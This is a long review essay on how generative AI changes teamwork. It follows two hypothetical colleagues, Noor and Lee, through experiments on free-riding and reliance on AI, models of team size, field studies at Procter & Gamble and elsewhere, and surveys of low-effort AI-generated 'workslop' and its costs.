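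These results mostly don't conflict, because the experiments tested different situations. A person who takes advice from AI still keeps the money from free-riding, so others have much more reason to suspect him than they have to suspect a labeled program. Feedback also matters. The Bonn players decided once and learned nothing about the others beforehand, so they had only their suspicions to guide them, whereas Mutzner and colleagues' players saw a group total after every round. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, since contributions in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment started at similar levels before anyone had seen a total.

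Lee may have used AI, so the Bonn experiment is the closest match for Noor's suspicions. It is a poor match for what happens next because Noor, unlike the Bonn players, will work with Lee again and see his pages. The Bonn players also didn't need to check each other's tokens, whereas Noor might both expect less effort from Lee and have to spend longer reading what he sends.

### Whether AI help makes people try less

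Other experiments looked at what people do when they themselves have AI help. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports one that predates the current generation of chatbots. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Some recruiters received recommendations from a program that was right about 85% of the time, and some from one that was right about 75%. Others got perfect recommendations or none. The recruiters knew how accurate their program was, practised with it on eight applications, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions.

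Recruiters with the 85% program made less accurate decisions than recruiters with the 75% program. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the program's recommendation. Aouad and colleagues' model predicts this kind of loss when AI becomes reliable enough for people to stop doing the work themselves. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. They improved on the 75% program's advice but did worse than less experienced recruiters when both used the 85% program.

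This is worrying for teams because the recruiters were supposed to be checking and had money at stake. Noor may read Lee's half less carefully if she believes his tool is usually right than if she thinks it is mediocre. But the recruiters only had to accept or reject a yes-or-no recommendation, and it's much harder to tell when someone has accepted ten pages of argument.

Experiments on group brainstorming are too small to settle whether AI causes loafing (working less hard in a group). In *Generative AI as a Teammate* (Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks, 2026), 28 people in seven groups of four brainstormed and evaluated ideas with a chatbot. Some participants left the effort to the AI, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. Matussek and colleagues concluded that AI doesn't inherently increase loafing, but with only seven groups, they could easily have missed a moderate increase.

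*Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025) studied 24 people who brainstormed in groups of three with and without AI, and also alone with AI. Groups with AI came up with significantly fewer human ideas, while quality didn't change significantly. People may have been loafing, or they may have sensibly saved time by not typing ideas the AI had already produced. Groups with AI did beat individuals with AI on originality, elaboration and flexibility, so the other people still added something.

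The evidence is stronger on what happens when AI help stops. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants solved problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and right answers earned no extra money.

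| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, original experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved repeat | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The original fractions experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could meet this threshold by copying the AI's answers. The repeat experiment instead screened participants with a test they took without AI, and the gap in solving fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, though it was in the reading experiment.

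How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. In the repeat, 61% of the participants with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start, although the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test.

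These people worked alone, so the experiments don't show free-riding. But they raise a problem for the theory about Noor and Lee, which assumes each member's quality target changes only when the time the work takes changes. Because no money depended on the answers, skipping a problem mostly shows how much effort a person thought it was worth. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast AI answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working unaided feels harder. If that is right, Noor could find an hour of checking references by hand less worthwhile after a month of drafting with AI, and she would lower her target for that part of the report. The experiments covered only about 15 minutes and tested people straight afterwards, so it's unclear whether the effect lasts until the next day, let alone builds up over months.

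### No experiment gave members different quality targets

None of these experiments put someone like Noor, who would work to get a much better result, in a team with someone like Lee, who wouldn't. The games in Bonn, and the game that Mutzner and colleagues used, paid every member by the same formula. The Nintendo teams shared a bonus, and the recruiters and the people solving fractions had no teammates.

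The closest study is *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), in which two people, one with flexible preferences and one with stronger ones, discussed a decision with an AI agent. The experiment compared three screen layouts that made the agent more or less prominent. Participants with stronger preferences reported less loafing in the Roundtable layout than in the other two, while those with flexible preferences reported no significant difference. The overall effect was borderline and based on self-reported effort. Feeling strongly about which option a group picks is also different from wanting the work done to a higher standard.

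So the predictions about who ends up repairing AI drafts still rest on models and on experiments from before AI. The Bonn result doesn't test them, because neither game gives anyone a reason to do what Noor does. When players expected less from the others, they could earn more only by giving less themselves.

A better test could start from Kölle's groups, in which one member valued the project more. If the possibility of AI lowered the other two members' contributions by 22%, as it did in Bonn, each would give about 5 tokens instead of 6.4, and the keen member would have to raise her contribution from 15.9 to 18.7 to keep the total the same. To resemble Noor's situation, the test would also need each improvement to be worth less as the project got better, and the others' contributions to have faults that take time to find. The theory predicts that the keen member would make up the difference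 as long as checking didn't take too long. Kölle's weak evidence that keen members cut back when the others did suggests that she might not.

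## Does AI change how teams divide their work?

The predictions so far are for a team that includes both Noor and Lee, however they divide the work. But a tool that can draft Lee's half also affects whether Noor needs him, and what he should do if he stays.

People split up work because someone who does one job all week gets better at it. Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits how finely they can split it. A village, for example, has too few patients to keep a heart surgeon busy. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, thought that the cost of coordinating specialists was usually the tighter limit.

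In their model, a product needs many tasks, and somebody has to do every one of them. The *n* members of a team take equal shares. The more members there are, the fewer tasks each has, and the more time each can spend learning to do them well:

output per member = *A* × *H*ᵞ × *n*ᶿ − *C*(*n*)

*A* is a constant, and *H* is general knowledge, which makes it easier to learn any particular skill. The exponents *γ* and *θ* measure how much general knowledge and narrower specialisation raise output. *C* is the coordination cost per member, including misunderstandings, parts that don't fit together, and shirking, which gets worse as each member's share of the result shrinks. Becker and Murphy point out that team members needn't have the same goals, so any time Noor loses because Lee wants less from the report also belongs in *C*.

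Suppose each member of a team of *n* people produces 12√*n* units before coordination, and coordinating with each teammate reduces that by 3 units. One person alone produces 12. In a team of four, each produces 24 and loses 9, which leaves 15. In a team of nine, each produces 36 and loses 24, which leaves 12. Output per person is highest in a team of four, but AI could change the best size in several ways.

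| What AI does | Best team size | Output per member at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 15 |
| Raises everyone's output by half | 9 | 30 |
| Raises everyone's output by half and removes most of the advantage of specialising (*θ* falls from 0.5 to 0.2) | 1 | 18 |
| Cuts coordination costs by a third | 9 | 20 |
| Doubles coordination costs, because members have to check each other's AI drafts | 1 | 12 |

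Becker and Murphy expected more knowledge to make larger, more specialised teams worthwhile. They estimated that at most 15% of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American doctors at the time they were writing. If AI works like an increase in general knowledge, colleagues should specialise further, each concentrating on something AI does badly.

But they also noticed that one person with two specialities can combine them without having to coordinate with anyone else. Many people take degrees in both law and economics for this reason. Fewer combine economics with medicine, because a medical degree takes much longer. AI makes it much quicker to acquire a passable second speciality, which favours smaller teams and people who work alone.

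### When Noor is better off alone

Suppose that in the report Noor and Lee divide into halves, Lee's half covers accounts that only he understands. Each ten points of quality in his half are worth 1.5 hours of her time to Noor, up to 80 points. Working with Lee takes her an hour of meetings and messages.

When Lee writes by hand, he stops at 40 points. His half is then worth six hours to Noor, or five after subtracting the time spent in meetings. Without him she would have no accounts, so she tolerates working with him.

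AI can now write a draft of the accounts that scores 50 points. If Lee passes on that draft unread, it is worth seven and a half hours to his teammate, or six and a half after subtracting the time she spends in meetings. She could get the same draft from the AI herself and skip the meetings, so she no longer needs Lee, even though his half is now better than the one he used to write.

Lee is worth keeping on the team if he uses what he knows. If he reads the draft and marks its faults, Noor can raise it to 80 in three hours. Her gain, less the time spent in meetings, is then eight hours, half an hour more than she gets alone. As before, she would have to offer Lee something in return for the marking.

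AI can therefore break up a team or give its members better jobs, depending on whether the weaker partner still contributes something the tool can't. Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* models two opposing effects on the size of laboratory teams. AI makes research cheaper, so laboratories take on more of it and need more people. It also takes over tasks that people can write down as explicit procedures, so each piece of research needs fewer people. In the model, team size can rise and then fall as AI improves, with at most one peak. For teams that do only such tasks, Fourie's 90% forecast intervals put the peak between 2026 and 2030, though those dates depend on his assumptions.

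### A one-day experiment at Procter & Gamble

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested whether AI can stand in for a colleague at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The final version, published in *Organization Science* in June 2026, covers 791 professionals, whom the researchers randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as early product teams at the company usually do.

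Everyone spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit, such as designing a new product or package. They came up with five ideas, picked one and developed it into a proposal. The company's leaders would see the best proposals. Outside experts scored every proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or how.

The table shows how much average quality exceeded that of people working alone without AI. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely that group's scores were spread.

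| | Alone | In a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | – | 0.24 (about 6%) |
| With AI | 0.37 (about 10%) | 0.39 (about 10%) |

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair produced a smaller gain, about 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The paper estimates that roughly 60% of AI's benefit to people working alone was help a partner would otherwise have provided. It describes this estimate as indicative, since pairs and individuals used AI differently.

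About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI reached the top tenth of all submissions, compared with about 8% from individuals with AI and 6% from individuals without it. However, a pair uses two people. If two individuals with AI each have an 8% chance and work independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is also about 15%. A company that needs only one excellent idea has about the same odds either way, but if the two work apart, somebody has to read both proposals and recognise the better one.

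Texts written with AI also take longer to read. Individuals with AI wrote nearly 890 words on average, compared with about 380 for those without it. For many participants, more than three quarters of the final text came from the AI's output.

People with AI also seem to have been worse at judging their own ideas. They chose the best of their five ideas about 37% of the time, while pairs without AI did so about half the time. The AI users' ideas were better to begin with, so the ones they chose were still better on average. The researchers suggest that AI may flatter people's first thoughts, where a colleague would object, or that people know an idea less well when they haven't developed it themselves. In a team, this matters most for the member with the highest quality target, who relies on someone noticing which version is best.

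The experiment gives the clearest evidence that AI lets one person cover two specialities. When working alone without AI, people from research and development proposed mostly technical solutions, and commercial people proposed mostly commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Employees who rarely worked on new products gained hardly anything from a partner, but about a third of a standard deviation from AI.

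The pairs' proposals showed a similar pattern. Without AI, they clustered at the technical or commercial end, as if one partner had usually got their way, but with AI, more of them fell in between. This is encouraging for colleagues who see a problem differently, but Noor and Lee disagree about how much work the report deserves, and combining their professional perspectives wouldn't resolve that.

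Participants used GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July 2024 sessions. Current models write much better drafts, so one person with AI would probably do even better now compared with a pair without it. The one-day format is a more serious limitation. Most partners barely knew each other, and they worked together on a video call while one of them shared a screen, so neither could go away for a week and return with a half they hadn't read. The researchers also scored each pair as a unit, so there is no way to tell from the scores whether one partner did most of the work.

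### How people treat an AI partner

Ju and Aral recorded the work in more detail. In their advertising experiment, partners shared a screen where both could write text, choose pictures and send messages, and the software logged every edit. The AI partner, built on GPT-4o, could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished advertisement. Participants had 40 minutes. They didn't learn until afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI, though nearly 95% of those with an AI guessed correctly.

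People with an AI partner each submitted 50% more advertisements than people with a human partner, but a pair of people still made more in total. On a seven-point scale, outside raters scored the text from human-AI teams about 0.3 points higher and the pictures about 0.1 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran some 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them almost five million times. Better text brought more clicks, but overall the advertisements from the two kinds of team did equally well.

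People divided the work differently with an AI than with a human partner, making 73% fewer edits to the text themselves and sending 56% more messages. A larger share of their messages gave instructions or discussed the task, and a smaller share was friendly conversation. The AI wrote about 58% of the text. The average for human partners was 50%, but it always is, because the two shares in each pair add up to 100%, so it doesn't show how evenly any particular pair shared the work.

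Ju and Aral suggest that people hesitate to load work onto a colleague because it seems unfair and leaves them owing a favor. Neither concern applies to software, so Noor can ask it for a fifth rewrite of the same paragraph, which she would be reluctant to ask of Lee. For someone with a high quality target, this may be one of the main attractions of working without a partner.

Teams that left more of the writing to the AI produced better text and more uniform advertisements. They also made fewer advertisements, possibly because the people who delegated most were less interested in the task. Text was more similar across human-AI teams than across pairs of people. If everyone in an office replaces a human partner with the same model, each report may improve, but the office may have fewer distinct ideas to choose from.

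Pairs of people who spent more of their messages on friendly conversation produced more advertisements, while people who did the same with an AI partner produced fewer and worse ones. Participants chose how much to chat, so the more capable pairs may simply have got on better. Still, the result is a reason not to treat small talk between colleagues as wasted time that AI can remove.

No one in the experiment worked alone without AI, so it can't separate the help AI gave from the time people saved by not having to agree with a partner. Neither this study nor the one at Procter & Gamble tested the arrangement most offices now have, in which several colleagues share a task and each has their own AI.

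### Four people in four separate conversations

Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, observed three teams of four applied AI researchers. Each team had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with any of several AI tools, including Claude Code and ChatGPT. A silent observer in each team noted what people asked the AI and what the team did with the answers.

Team members mostly worked in private conversations with their own AI tools, and they produced results faster than their teams could read them. Sankaran and Banerjee call this a consumption bottleneck. One participant wrote that "AI is multiplier for personal work not team work". In one team, a member used Claude to draft a summary of the team's hypotheses, but it was full of acronyms the others didn't know. Another team waited for someone to pick a dataset. In a third, one member combined everyone's output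 using their own judgement.

This is an example of Becker and Murphy's coordination cost. When four people divided a paper, each could once hand over only a limited amount in 100 minutes. With AI, each can hand over a full draft, and whoever joins the parts together has to read four times as much as they wrote. If the members have different quality targets, the member with the highest target will probably do this work.

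The three teams noticed the problem and adapted. One decided to design its experiment without AI, because a mistake there would have ruined everything after it. When asked what they would change, all three wanted to work through the stages together, one after another, instead of in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model.

Observers logged 33 exchanges with AI. The teams accepted one answer as it was and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. People may have checked those 27 privately, or the observers may have been too busy to write it down, so the missing records don't mean that nobody checked them.

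The study was a pilot and can only suggest what to test next. All twelve researchers came from one organisation, no team worked without AI, and nobody scored the papers. Teams of four with 100 minutes to write a paper would probably have complained about the lack of time to read even without AI. Stronger models might make the bottleneck worse by producing more text, or ease it by producing text that needs less checking.

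Working closely together around one AI doesn't always improve the work. Sankaran and Banerjee describe an experiment by Farach and colleagues with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. Some pairs talked a task through aloud and then had Microsoft's Copilot write a document from the transcript. Their documents scored about five points lower on a 22-point scale, and they were less likely to finish one. The timing of the sessions, dropouts and a grading method sensitive to length may explain part of the gap.

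### Whether colleagues still listen to each other

An AI can also join a team's conversation, which may affect how the human members treat each other. Nixon, Choi and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, studied this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, described in SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026). Undergraduates spent about 18 minutes in a group chat deciding whether to send a rescue team after a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students, and sixteen had two students and an AI given the persona of a fellow student.

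The AI wrote more than anyone else in all sixteen of its groups but added less new information than the students did. Students in these groups picked up on each other's ideas less than those in all-student groups, averaging 0.065 compared with 0.098 on a measure of how closely people's messages followed from those of their teammates. They also felt that influence was less equally shared. The more of the conversation the AI took up, the less valued the students felt, although this pattern comes from only sixteen groups.

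The groups with AI had two students instead of three, so part of the difference may come from having one fewer person to talk to. The model was also a small one, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and an AI that spoke less might have done less harm. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) reports no significant difference between teams with and without an AI teammate in how many messages people wrote or how evenly they shared the conversation. Both findings can be right, because people can write as much as ever while responding less to each other. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), where teammates jointly controlled a craft, people talked less often and more briefly in teams with an AI.

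The Irvine researchers then followed 17 student teams for longer in *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026). Each team had a short weekly chat with the same AI teammate for five weeks. In some teams, the AI questioned ideas that everyone had accepted quickly. In the others, it encouraged quiet members and offered no ideas of its own, and students rated it less helpful every week. One student called it an "annoying cheerleader". Yet the teams with the encouraging AI had a lower opinion of their own collaboration than the other teams did at the start, and a higher one at the end.

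The AI may have drawn the quiet members in, as the researchers intended, or the students may have grown closer by putting up with it together. Nixon and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, since the teams that rated their AI least helpful improved the most. The study had no all-human teams for comparison, so it can't show whether the AI helped. It does suggest that an 18-minute chat between strangers is a poor guide to what happens in a team that meets every week.

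### What is lost when colleagues stop asking

When Lee wrote the accounts by hand, he had to ask Noor which figures she planned to use. She could tell from his question that he had started, roughly how far he had got, and whether he had understood the task. If he asks a chatbot instead, he gets a quicker answer, but she learns none of this until she sees his finished half.

Through those questions, colleagues unintentionally did some monitoring of each other's effort. In Cheng and colleagues' model, workers who could see each other's effort needed smaller bonuses, because each knew that slacking would make the next person slack too. Colleagues who work in separate AI conversations lose that knowledge. They also lose a milder pressure to work, because people often open a file to avoid the awkwardness of telling a colleague that they haven't.

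Seeing less of each other's effort could also do some good. Contributions in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment fell round after round partly because players saw how little others were giving and gave less themselves. If Noor can't see Lee slacking, she may go on assuming that he is doing his share. But the Bonn experiment suggests that people don't assume this when they know a teammate might be using AI.

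De Stefano and Oseguera (2026), in *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, have registered a field experiment that should show how much AI reduces contact between coworkers. They planned to hire 330 freelancers through Upwork, have them work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, and log how often, when and why they consult their teammate or supervisor. In some pairs, people earn a bonus based on experts' ratings of the work, and in others, the bonus is based on their partner's opinion of them. Comparing the two could show whether people keep talking to their partner when their pay depends on that partner's opinion.

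AI also affects what Noor can demand from Lee. In the first version of their report, Noor did all 80 points at ten minutes each. The result was worth 800 minutes to Lee, who would have gained 100 working alone. If Noor had threatened to leave, he should have been willing to do up to 700 minutes of work to keep her.

With a free AI draft worth 50 points, Lee can get about 594 minutes of value on his own without doing any work. Noor's 80-point report is still worth 800 minutes to him, so he would now work at most 206 minutes to keep her. That is far less than before, but the report needs only another 300 minutes of work, so her threat is still strong enough to get him to do half. To enforce that bargain, though, she has to know whether he really spent his 150 minutes on the report, and in two minutes he could generate something that looks like 150 minutes of work.

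## How much low-effort AI work reaches colleagues, and who pays for it?

Researchers have begun asking people in Noor's position how often colleagues send them poor AI-generated work. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) coined the term workslop for such work in their Harvard Business Review article *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*. The researchers were from Stanford and BetterUp, which sells leadership coaching.

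### What recipients report

In August and September 2025, researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers, giving them a definition of workslop but not the word. About 40% said they had received some in the previous month. These recipients estimated that it made up 15.4% of the content they received at work, and that they spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each incident. Using respondents' salaries, the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected worker, and over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

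One worker in finance described having to choose between rewriting a colleague's AI-generated work, making him rewrite it, and accepting it as good enough. Noor has the same choices with Lee's half. A retail director checked the information they had received, set up meetings with other supervisors about it, and still had to redo the work, so one bad document can take up several people's time.

*Workslop*, a preprint by Liebscher and colleagues, covers 962 full-time US desk workers. Of these, 38% had received workslop from colleagues, and dealing with it took them about 3.4 hours a month. More than half (52.7%) said they had sent some themselves. *AI Workslop* (2026), Karl de Fine Licht's paper on the ethics of the practice, adds that recipients had received it from an average of 2.2 colleagues, about one in five of those they regularly worked with.

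The two sets of figures agree closely, but they may come partly from the same people. Liebscher also co-wrote the Harvard Business Review article, and BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives the size of the September 2025 survey as 1,004 in one place and 1,150 in another. The preprint's 962 people could be those who remained from one large sample after the researchers removed unusable answers. If so, the preprint would be a closer analysis of the first survey, not independent confirmation of it.

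A full-time month has about 170 working hours, so recipients lose roughly 2% of their time. Averaged over everyone, including the 62% who received none, the loss is about 1.3 hours a month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* presents the 15.4% figure as a share of all work received, but only people who had encountered workslop gave an estimate. If they were 40% of the sample and everyone else received none, the overall share would be about 6%.

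The estimates also don't fit together well. If each incident takes almost two hours, 3.4 hours a month is fewer than two incidents. If those incidents made up 15.4% of the work people received, they would receive only about a dozen pieces a month, far too few for most desk jobs. Most workslop probably takes moments to deal with, and the two-hour figure may describe the incidents people remembered because they were bad.

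### How many people admit to sending it

Estimates of how many people send workslop vary much more. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* reported that 18% of those who used AI at work admitted sending AI-generated content that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. Four months later, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) put the share of senders at 53%, citing the same survey of 1,150 people.

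The wording could explain much of this gap. The 53% comes from a question about how much of the AI-generated work people sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. Anyone who answered above zero counted as a sender, including someone who thought one email in fifty fell short. Fewer people would say yes if asked directly whether they send such work, because many would think the question meant sending it regularly. The 18% could also be the people above a higher cutoff on the same scale, since one in ten respondents said at least half of the AI-generated work they sent was poor.

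Neither figure measures deliberate corner-cutting. A draft can be unhelpful even if its sender worked on it for an hour.

More people admit to sending workslop than report receiving it. This may be because the question about receiving it covered only one month, and because recipients can't always tell when the sender barely read a draft.

### Who sends it, and why

In the first survey, 40% of workslop passed between peers, 18% went from staff to their managers, and 16% came down from managers or people above them. In BetterUp's figures, 54% of managers received it, compared with 38.5% of other staff, perhaps because more people send managers work.

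In a January 2026 survey by Zety, which sells résumé templates, more than half of 1,000 people who had already encountered workslop said they had received it from a manager or supervisor. HR Dive reported this as more than half of US workers. Many respondents could have received workslop from a manager only once, even if most of it came from peers.

In Liebscher and colleagues' survey, people were more likely to send workslop if they trusted AI highly, had little say over how they used it, or worked for an organisation that encouraged them to use it. They were also more likely to send it if they had low psychological safety, meaning they felt less able to admit mistakes or ask for help without suffering for it.

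Most of these predictors describe people unlike Lee, who simply wants less from the report. Someone who trusts AI too much may aim for the same quality as Noor but overestimate the draft. Someone who is afraid to admit that a section is unfinished has a reason to hand in anything passable. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock call workslop a management failure. In their data, 41% of employees said leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions, and workslop senders mainly blamed having too much to do.

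A software worker in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) reported getting more work and less time to do it because managers now assumed that everything could go faster. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, the online shopping company Shopify made AI use "a baseline expectation" for all staff. In September 2026, its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, complained about unreviewed AI output being passed on to co-workers (Southern, *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, 2026).

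But none of the four predictors measures how good a person thinks the work needs to be, so they can't show how much indifference matters. People who send poor work would also rather say they were overloaded than that they didn't care. Jeffrey Hancock, the Stanford researcher behind the surveys, told Fortune (2025) that teams with high standards whose members critique each other experience less workslop, which suggests that quality targets matter. Recipients also traced workslop to about one in five close colleagues. If pressure from above were the only cause, people under the same management should send it at similar rates, although the colleagues who sent it may have had the heaviest workloads.

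Overload can also lower the quality a person aims for, so a sender can be both under pressure and aiming low. The surveys give more direct evidence of pressure and misplaced trust in AI than of indifference, but we can't tell from them how many senders fall into each group.

De Fine Licht argues that workslop, unlike shirking, doesn't show recipients how much effort the sender made. His paper also cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people were much more willing to let a machine cheat for them when they could give it a vague goal instead of an explicit instruction. Someone who types "draft the report" may similarly not fully notice that they are leaving work for a colleague.

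### What recipients expect from senders

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people at Microsoft and a later survey of 1,534 employees in July and August 2026. One optional question asked what counts as good or bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches the respondent. The researchers sorted 991 written answers by the points in them.

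| Point made | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Senders should read and verify the work first | 63.6% |
| Senders should understand the work and be able to answer for it | 21.8% |
| Work that senders skip becomes work for the reader | 18.9% |
| Senders should challenge the AI's output instead of accepting it | 16.6% |
| Readers look for signs that a person reviewed the work, and lose trust when they find none | 15.0% |
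| Senders should say that they used AI, and how much | 11.9% |
| Senders should say what they checked | 4.8% |

People answered in their own words and could make several points, so a low percentage doesn't mean that everyone else disagreed.

Most respondents thus wanted the sender to do the first check. This makes sense if the sender knows the subject better than the reader. Otherwise it saves less work, because the reader may have to repeat the check. Fourteen people objected to senders who skip the check and attach a note asking the reader to verify the content.

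One respondent thought it disrespectful to send something that takes longer to understand than it took to create. That rule would exclude some useful drafts. If Lee spends five minutes on a draft that saves him four hours, and Noor needs an extra half hour to read it, she spends six times as long on it as he did. Together, they still save about three and a half hours, though she may reasonably want something in return for her extra time.

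The Microsoft employees also disagreed about how good the work should be. One wrote that "settling is not good enough", while another wanted co-workers to recognise when they had achieved the outcome and stop fine-tuning. Seventeen people accepted rough AI output if the sender made its status, purpose and standard clear. One interviewee wanted the person assigning the work to be just as clear, for example by saying whether it deserves six to eight hours of effort. If colleagues state their targets before anyone writes a draft, they can at least find out then that they disagree.

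Choudhuri and colleagues invited 20,000 employees of one technology company and got responses from 10.7%, so people with strong feelings about coworkers' AI use may be overrepresented. The answers show what respondents thought senders should do, not how often senders do it.

### Hidden AI use and lost trust

Recipients who report workslop often have to guess whether AI wrote it. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) describes the authors' survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, conducted under a research partnership with the consulting firm KPMG. The survey found that 61% had avoided revealing their AI use and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. Two thirds of those who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. These figures don't show how often people did these things or how much of the unchecked output was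 bad.

Some people try to hide their AI use. In the interview study *The Fabricated Front* (2026), an employee described editing AI-generated reports to sound more personal, and perhaps adding a grammatical error, so that colleagues would think a human wrote them. Recipients can miss AI-generated work like this, and they can also blame AI for a bad memo that a colleague wrote without it. Surveys of recipients could therefore underestimate or overestimate workslop, and nobody knows which error is larger.

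Guesses can still damage working relationships. In the first survey, about half of recipients came to see the sender as less creative, capable and reliable, 42% as less trustworthy and 37% as less intelligent. About a third said they were less likely to want to work with that person again. One Microsoft employee described being "on guard for any future work" from such a colleague. In Kuhle's model, readers check authors they don't fully trust, so after a bad draft, recipients can also spend time checking later drafts that turn out to be fine, which the two-hour figure doesn't include.

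Loss of trust could also discourage people from sending workslop. About a third of recipients told teammates or managers about it. But someone who worked hard on a draft that turned out badly also loses trust, while a sender who carefully removes the signs of AI may not. Even careful users have a reason to hide their use of AI, because people can lose standing just by admitting it.

Standards may fall if nobody objects to low-quality AI output. Hancock told UNLEASH (2025) that when employees see others accept or overlook it, this "lowers the standard for everyone". Conditional cooperators would lower their own standards in response, but the workslop surveys didn't follow teams over time to see whether this happens.

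### What company records show

Software companies record who wrote and who reviewed each piece of work, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is added. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

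Output per engineer had nearly doubled by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

The reviewers don't seem to have let through many more serious errors. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. The code may have been good enough to need less human attention, or the automated reviewers may have caught the errors. But developers usually reverse a change because something breaks, so these measures could miss code that works but is hard to maintain. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

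Quality looks worse in broader data. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the software analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

Faster growth in review time doesn't necessarily mean a net loss. Suppose a developer spends 20 hours a week writing code and two reviewing it. If AI cuts writing time by 20%, review time would have to triple to cancel out the four hours saved. Recorded review times can also include waiting. He and colleagues' measure, for example, runs from the first human review until the pull request is merged or closed, including any nights. Neither set of records shows how many hours reviewers spent reading, or how much of what they read was workslop.

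### When the extra work outweighs the time saved

The $9 million estimate counts recipients' time but not the time senders saved. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* puts the average time per incident at one hour and 51 minutes, about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work. This could mean that the sender would have needed an hour and a half to do it properly, so most of the work moved from the sender to the recipient, or that the recipient would have spent an hour and a half on it anyway. Either way, the extra time is closer to 20 minutes than to two hours, and at the same wages the estimate would fall to less than $2 million.

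BetterUp nevertheless calls $9 million "a floor, not a ceiling", on a page that also advertises its services. Its chief executive co-wrote the article that blames workslop on management and recommends building trust and confidence. The company has a commercial interest in the problem being seen as large and as management's fault, though this doesn't make the survey answers wrong.

The surveys also don't compare their results with the time people spent on colleagues' poor work before AI. When Lee wrote his half by hand, he and Noor each spent four hours. With an AI draft worth 50 points, he spends none, and she spends three hours plus the time it takes to check the draft. If checking takes an hour and a half, she could truthfully report losing four and a half hours to his AI draft, even though she spends only half an hour more than before and the pair saves three and a half hours overall.

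The pair would lose time overall only if checking took more than five hours. Noor would leave the draft unrepaired well before that, and a time log would then show a large saving because it wouldn't record the worse report. An employee who has to deliver a correct report however long it takes can't give up so easily, so the loss is more likely to show up in the hours worked. In other cases, the missing checks harm the client. Lockey and Gillespie give the example of Deloitte Australia, which apologised in October 2025 for AI-generated errors in a A$440,000 government report.

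Surveys about workslop also leave out the AI drafts that caused no trouble. If AI saves senders half an hour per document and each bad document takes colleagues almost two hours to deal with, the organisation loses time only if more than about one document in four is bad. If AI saves ten minutes per document, that threshold falls to about one in twelve.

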